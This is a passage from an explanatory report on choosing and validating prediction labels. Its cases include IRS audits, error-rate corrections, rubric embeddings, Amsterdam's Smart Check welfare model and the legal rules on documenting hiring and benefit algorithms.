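Whether the dollar label raises more money depends on whether the IRS has a fixed number of audits or a fixed budget. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Switching the label from credits to total underreporting would raise the share of audits that go to claimants with substantial business income from 3% to 93%, and the average cost of an audit from about $33 to $345. If the number of audits stays the same, each audit costs $312 more on average and uncovers about $4,200 more. If the budget stays the same, the IRS can afford only about a tenth as many audits, and each would have to uncover six times the average in the table to match the total from auditing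 credits.

Black and colleagues found a similar problem across all taxpayers. With a budget of $125 million and no adjustment for the cost of each audit, the audits selected by the random forest trained on dollars found $2.2 billion, while those selected by the yes-or-no version found $3.7 billion. When the researchers instead chose the audits with the highest return per dollar spent, every model's selections were concentrated on people with low incomes. A team comparing labels should therefore hold the scarce resource constant, which may be money or trained staff rather than the number of cases.

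Audits of low-income taxpayers are cheap partly because the IRS does most of them by post and rules against taxpayers who don't reply. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75% of postal audits of the credit ended in a finding against the taxpayer because of undeliverable mail, no reply or an inadequate reply. A model trained on those findings would partly learn to predict who doesn't answer letters. The random audits avoid much of this problem because examiners check nearly the whole return.

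### Correcting for known error rates

Sometimes no better label exists, but researchers know how often the available one is wrong. Let α now stand for the false positive rate, the chance that the label is 1 when the true outcome is 0, and β for the false negative rate, the chance that it is 0 when the true outcome is 1. If p* is a person's true probability, the probability of a positive label is

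p = (1 − β)p* + α(1 − p*)

and so

p* = (p − α)/(1 − α − β)

With α at 5% and β at 40%, a predicted label rate of 16% implies a true rate of 20% (0.11/0.55).

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, build the correction into training by changing the penalty for each error. Write L₁ for the usual penalty when the true answer is 1 and L₀ for the penalty when it is 0. The new penalties are

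label 1: [(1 − α)L₁ − βL₀]/(1 − α − β)

label 0: [(1 − β)L₀ − αL₁]/(1 − α − β)

If the true outcome is 1, the label is 1 with probability 1 − β and 0 with probability β. Averaging the two penalties in those proportions cancels the L₀ terms and leaves L₁. When the true outcome is 0, the L₁ terms cancel and leave L₀. On average, then, the penalty is the same as if the model were trained on the true outcomes.

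Guerdan and colleagues extend earlier methods by letting the error rates depend on past decisions. In the health cost data, they found that cost had a false positive rate of 0.37 among patients outside the extra-care programme and 0.64 among those in it, perhaps because closer supervision generates bills. The false negative rates were 0.39 outside the programme and 0.13 in it. Because a single correction would be wrong for both groups, they correct each group separately and reweight its members to resemble the whole population.

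Besides needing the error rates, the method assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and that every kind of person had some chance of either decision. Its most restrictive assumption is that the error rates are the same for everyone who received the same decision. Errors that meet this condition, like the clerks' random mistakes in pupils' results, don't change the order of the scores, so correcting them makes no difference to a programme with a fixed number of places.

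Other versions of the method allow error rates to differ between groups, and correction can then change the order. Suppose 24% of people like Ana and 20% of people like Cal have a diagnosis, and doctors never diagnose anyone by mistake. If doctors miss 20% of cases in Ana's group and 50% in Cal's, the true rates are 30% and 40%, and Cal should come first. If they miss 20% in both groups, the true rate in Cal's group is 25%, and Ana should come first. A team that doesn't know the miss rates can run a sensitivity analysis, but it may find that the ranking depends entirely on which rates it assumes.

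Guerdan and colleagues also show how to estimate the rates α and β from the label alone. Their method assumes that some people are certain not to have the outcome and others are certain to have it. The lowest predicted label rate is then α, and the highest is 1 − β. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether such people exist. The estimates also depend on the most extreme predictions, which are often the least reliable.

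Correction can't fix a very poor label either. For patients outside the programme, 1 − α − β is only 0.24, so dividing by it makes any random error in the estimated label rate about four times as large.

### A small sample of better labels

An organisation can avoid many of these assumptions by measuring the construct properly in a few cases. The tax studies depend on random audits for this. In 2014 the IRS carried out about 781,000 ordinary audits of returns that already looked suspicious. It carried out only about 14,000 to 15,000 random audits a year, but these included people whom nobody suspected, so researchers could use them to simulate any other way of choosing whom to audit.

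If the sample is large enough, a team can train a model on it directly, as both studies did. A smaller sample can supply the error rates for a correction, or serve as a final check on models trained on the ordinary label. To estimate a false negative rate of about 40% to within five percentage points, the team needs roughly 370 people who truly have the outcome. If one person in ten has it, the team has to measure about 3,700 people, and as many again for each additional group whose error rate might differ.

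The sample has to be random, or at least random within known categories, and to include people whom the current system leaves out. A hospital that thoroughly examined only patients already in its extra-care programme would learn little about those it had overlooked. The improvement in the label also has to hold for everyone. Black and colleagues note that even the random audits miss some tax evasion by people with high incomes, so a model trained on them may still select too few of these people for audit.

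### Labels from experts who agree

Experts' past decisions can contain information that recorded outcomes lack. For example, a child welfare worker may recognise danger in a case that never leads to foster care. But experts also make mistakes and have prejudices, so copying all their decisions would be unwise. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed training the model on experts' decisions in the kinds of case where experts agree, and on recorded outcomes elsewhere.

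Suppose nearly every hotline worker would investigate a report of an infant with unexplained fractures, but workers differ over reports of an untidy home. The training label for the first kind of case would be "investigate", even if the child never entered foster care. For the second kind, the label would be the later outcome in the records.

Usually only one worker handles each case, so nobody can observe agreement directly. The method infers it by modelling workers' decisions and checking whether the model's confidence in similar cases comes from many workers or just a few. This requires enough workers to have seen comparable cases, and records detailed enough to show which cases are comparable.

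The more serious assumption is that experts agree because of what they know. If hotline workers all treat poverty as a sign of neglect, the training labels will contain that shared prejudice. Before using the method, a team should look for evidence that experts are right when they agree, perhaps by having a separate panel investigate a small sample of cases in depth.

### Rubric embeddings

The last repair keeps the label unchanged but limits what the model can learn from it. Isley and colleagues asked experts which features belong in the model, instead of looking for harmful features to drop.

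For the master's programme in public policy, they and the admissions staff drew up 396 items: 335 on academic record, 39 on recommendation letters, 14 on essays and 8 on work history. A language model scored every application on each item, and people reviewed cases where its scores differed from human assessments. The resulting list of numbers is a rubric embedding. It differs from a text embedding in that people chose what each number stands for.

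Isley and colleagues had added an artificial bias in favour of men to the admissions scores. They measured how much of it each model absorbed by rewriting applications to read as a man's or a woman's and comparing the predictions. For a model trained on text embeddings, the expected gap in points is

−0.67 + 2b × 0.912

where b is the average number of points added to men's scores and taken from women's. The 0.912 is how far rewriting an application shifts a model's estimate of the chance that the applicant is a man. At the largest bias, 2.5 points, the same application would score about 3.9 points higher as a man's, on a scale from 4 to 20. The rubric model had virtually no gap at any level of bias.

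Two simpler remedies worked less well. Isley and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other signs of gender from the text before computing embeddings, but a model could still predict gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 81.2%. They also tried averaging each applicant's predictions as a man and as a woman. Averaging closes the gap by design, but the text model had slightly underrated men when the label was unbiased, so averaging penalised women in that case. At every level of bias, the rubric model's top fifth of applicants had the most even balance of men and women and the highest true scores.

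The experiment suits the method well, because the artificial bias depended only on gender and the rubric left gender out. Real prejudice may work through the rubric items. For example, Isley and colleagues note that women may be more likely to do public service. If past admissions officers undervalued women, the model may learn to give public service too little weight, and no rubric that includes public service can prevent this. The gender balance stayed stable in their tests, but they didn't test this kind of bias.

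A rubric also takes a lot of expert time. Excluding group membership isn't always right, because a rubric that left out race could underestimate some groups' risk even with a good label, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' diabetes model did.

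## Deciding whether a label is good enough to deploy

Even after testing and repair, a label will differ somewhat from the construct, and someone has to decide whether to use it anyway. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue against using it unless the developer can justify doing so. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future, then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. This definition excludes police forecasts about places and models that learn to copy past human judgements.

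### The argument against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues imagine a state, West Dakota, that abolishes its minimum driving age. Anyone can get a licence if they pass a driving test and a model predicts that they have a low risk of an accident. Because accidents are rare, the developers use speeding violations as the label, and the roads become less safe than the state had hoped.

Speeding is an example of what Wang and colleagues call target-construct mismatch. They expect such mismatches almost everywhere, for several reasons. The construct may be impossible to observe, as with crime. The developer's goal may differ from the public's, as when the police want to issue more speeding tickets and everyone else wants safer roads. Or the goal may have too many parts for one variable to capture. For example, a company that hires salespeople by predicted sales may end up with staff who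 are rude to customers and don't help their colleagues.

A mismatch between the label and what the model should predict undermines a developer's claim of accuracy and, if the mismatch is related to race, any claim of fairness too. Social scientists also work with imperfect proxies, but they mostly use them to study groups. When a court or an employer uses one, the error affects a particular person's freedom or job.

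The paper makes six other objections. Good predictions don't always lead to good decisions, training data rarely match the people the model is used on, and social outcomes are hard to predict. Differences in error rates between groups can't be fixed by technical means alone, a proper appeals process uses up the savings from automation, and people change their behaviour to get better scores.

Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages to see how often these problems occur. They found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization and chose eight that were widespread, had serious consequences and were well enough documented to study.

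| System | What it predicts | Evidence of target-construct mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Concrete |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Concrete |
| Optum ImpactPro | Medical risk | Concrete |
| HireVue | Job performance | Partial |
| EAB Navigate | Dropping out of school | Partial |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Partial |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide | Partial |
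| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Partial |

They found concrete evidence for 22 of the 56 combinations of the seven objections and eight systems. For the other 34, they relied on research into similar systems or on their own analysis. They attribute the missing evidence mainly to companies' secrecy and a lack of published research. They chose the systems for their importance, so the results may not hold for a typical system. Showing that a system has a flaw also doesn't show that the flaw outweighs the system's benefits.

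Wang and colleagues argue that a system must at least deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise, because the public accepted it on that basis. At present, campaigners and researchers have to show that a system is harmful once it is already in use. Wang and colleagues want developers and the organisations deploying their systems to justify them beforehand, by answering 27 questions about the seven objections. They expect stronger answers when more is at stake and when people can't go elsewhere, so a court that detains people needs far more justification than a travel agency that guesses who might want a holiday.

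The case for moving the burden to the developer holds even if some of the 56 objections are wrong. Outsiders seldom have the data to audit a label, so if the developer doesn't check it for problems, probably nobody else can.

### Comparing a model with current practice

An organisation that rejects a model still has to make its decisions, and people use flawed proxies too. A judge without a risk score still reads the defendant's arrest record. Doctors who could override the cost-based health score corrected little of its bias. Liu and colleagues use Johnson and Zhang's term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a model. Johnson and Zhang studied priority categories for housing vouchers and found a loose mixture of ideas about who deserves help, who has ties to the area and who is in poor health. No one had formally specified which housing outcomes the categories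 were meant to achieve.

Wang and colleagues partly accept this point. They say a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, either leaves the flaws in place or causes other serious harm. But an organisation can't assume that current practice is worse than the system. It needs to compare the two, and the comparison must meet several conditions.

1. Apply both processes to the same cases. If the model screens this year's applications and caseworkers screened last year's, the applicants may have changed.
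2. Judge the results by something that neither process produced. If caseworkers' opinions count as the truth, the comparison will favour whichever process agrees with them.
3. Include some cases that neither process selected. Otherwise, nobody will find out what both of them missed.
4. Look at decisions and their results as well as accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates at Georgia State University by seven percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout, by contrast, suggested weak effects or none. Accuracy figures couldn't have shown which programme would help students.
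5. Include other alternatives. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. A simple model with two features did almost as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.

The alternatives could also include a partial lottery, which chooses at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. That might suit the tutoring programme if the district can tell which pupils are behind but can't reliably rank them. It wouldn't suit bail, where people in the same situation have a strong claim to the same treatment.

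Average error rates can hide the fact that a single model makes the same mistake about similar people every time. Caseworkers make different mistakes from one another, so an applicant whom one caseworker treats unfairly might do better with another.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam carried out more of this comparison than most organisations do. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. Ordinarily, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to a city policy adviser, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped that Smart Check would eventually take over the initial screening, so that investigators would bother fewer people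 and find more errors.

Amsterdam's welfare fraud model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out age, gender, nationality and postcode. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The label was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

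This label recorded city staff's judgement of people whom other staff had already chosen to investigate. It clearly wasn't a record of fraud, because more than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, while an advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. Strictly, Smart Check falls outside Wang and colleagues' definition because it copied human judgements. They say that such a model inherits every weakness of human judgement except inconsistency.

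#### Tests before the pilot

The city first ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
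| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. It found the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people.

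To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among investigation-worthy applications, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. It did the opposite for the other applications. Afterwards, the shares of people wrongly flagged in the two groups were almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

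All of these tests treated staff's judgement as the truth. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the original model flagged 530, of whom staff considered 177 not worth investigating. If staff had been too suspicious of 50 of the other 353, the share of applicants wrongly flagged would have been 22.7%, not 17.7%. Reweighting can't fix this, because the city used the same kind of judgement to decide whether reweighting had worked. The city could have tested the label itself by having two investigators assess the same files independently, without seeing the applicants' nationalities.

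#### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also reappeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch people and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged.

The cause isn't clear. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging was too low, because cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among new applicants. Suppose a model catches 80% of the cases worth investigating and wrongly flags 25% of the others. If half of all applications are worth investigating, 76% of its flags will be right, but that falls to 19% if only 7% are worth investigating, which is roughly the share that caseworkers flagged.

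Raising the threshold would have reduced flags but wouldn't explain why the bias changed direction. Some of the change could be chance. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

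Accounts also differ on how the city compared the model with its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, in which case the city could not have compared the two on the same applications.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a system with so much bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model, but he accepted that the city couldn't say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. A council member wondered whether that money could have paid for more staff to contact residents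 in person.

Stopping was reasonable, since the model had missed every goal the city set for it. But stopping sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but has postponed it several times.

### Counting every inaccurate claim as fraud

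Coston explains that fraud is hard to establish because it depends on what the claimant intended. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions therefore used a label that counted any inaccuracy in a claim, whether deliberate or an honest mistake. This label depends less on an investigator's opinion than "investigation-worthy" does, but it matches fraud less closely.

Suppose 1,000 claimants have steady wages and another 1,000 have hours and health that change from month to month. Each group files 20 fraudulent claims. Honest mistakes affect 30 claims in the steady group and 120 in the other, because people with changing circumstances have more to report. The label counts both fraud and mistakes, so it will be positive for 5% of the steady group and 14% of the other. A model trained on it will rate the second group as nearly three times as risky, even though both groups commit the same amount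 of fraud.

Coston reports that independent investigations later found systematically more errors for some disability and age groups. The invented example shows one way this could happen, but the findings alone don't show that the label was the cause.

The same label might be fine for another purpose. If a high score leads to a phone call to help the claimant correct the form, any inaccuracy is worth predicting. If it leads to a suspended payment or a fraud investigation, most of the people it affects may have done nothing dishonest. An organisation should therefore approve a label for a particular use, and reconsider it if the use changes.

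### What to put on record

A written record lets someone outside the team check the decision, and makes it harder to change the goal later without anyone noticing. The table shows what the record might contain for a system that screens welfare applications.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and construct | Which applications to investigate; whether the applicant would receive money they aren't entitled to |
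| Rejected labels, with reasons | Proven fraud, because intent is rarely established; any inaccuracy, because most are honest mistakes |
| Measurement model | An error enters the data only if a caseworker refers the file and an investigator finds the error and considers it serious; both steps vary between staff |
| Test results | How often two investigators agree; error rates by group; every version tried, including those that failed |
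| Comparison with current practice | How many errors the model and the caseworkers each find in the same applications, for the same number of investigations |
| Conditions for withdrawing approval | The model finds fewer errors than caseworkers do; the gap between groups passes an agreed limit; benefit rules or labelling instructions change |

The other validity questions can go under test results. If the organisation has chosen between need and benefit as its construct, the reasons belong in the first row.

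The conditions for withdrawal should be specific enough that two people would agree on whether they have been met. The organisation should set a minimum number of cases, so that it doesn't react to chance, and name someone with the authority to stop the system. If Amsterdam had agreed on a limit and a sample size in advance, de Koning and Groot Wassink would have had less to disagree about.

The record also needs to include what happened after deployment. The *Researchworthiness* entry in a public Algorithm Register in the Netherlands describes Smart Check's data, its purpose and the staff who check its advice. The city also wrote there, before the pilot proved otherwise, that the model judges applications better than staff do and treats almost all groups more equally. The entry was last changed in September 2025 and now lists Smart Check as out of use, but it still includes both claims and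 gives no results from the pilot.

### Legal duties

Some of this documentation will become compulsory in the European Union. Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to state their assumptions about their training and test data, in particular about what the data are supposed to measure and represent, and to examine the data for possible biases. A developer who uses cost to represent need would have to state that assumption. The Article doesn't specify how much evidence the developer needs for it, so a weak justification might still pass.

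After the postponement, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and decisions about eligibility for public benefits. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In the United States, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have given employers similar guidance since 1978. They explain how to justify a test that screens out one group more than another. One way is a criterion validity study, with job performance as the criterion. The criterion must represent important work behaviour or results, and employers should examine it for anything that would unfairly alter one group's scores. An employer that validates a hiring model against supervisors' ratings should therefore check whether the supervisors are biased. Because a model's label and its criterion are often the same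 variable, this guidance in effect applies to labels too.

The federal government is withdrawing the Guidelines. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that they are unconstitutional to the extent that they allow liability for unequal effects alone. The government's personnel office, OPM (2026), then removed them from its rules for federal hiring but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related and based on sound job analysis.

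The version from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) matters most for private employers. It was still in force in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). On 16 October, the EEOC sent the White House a rule to review that would withdraw that version's main provisions. The agency planned to finish the rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027.

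Withdrawing the Guidelines won't change Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which requires an employer whose selection method has a disparate impact to show that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Federal agencies may bring fewer cases, but applicants can still sue, and National Law Review notes that courts may continue to find the Guidelines' validation principles persuasive. New Jersey and Illinois also have rules on discriminatory effects from AI in hiring. An employer who can't explain why a label represents good work could still lose in court.
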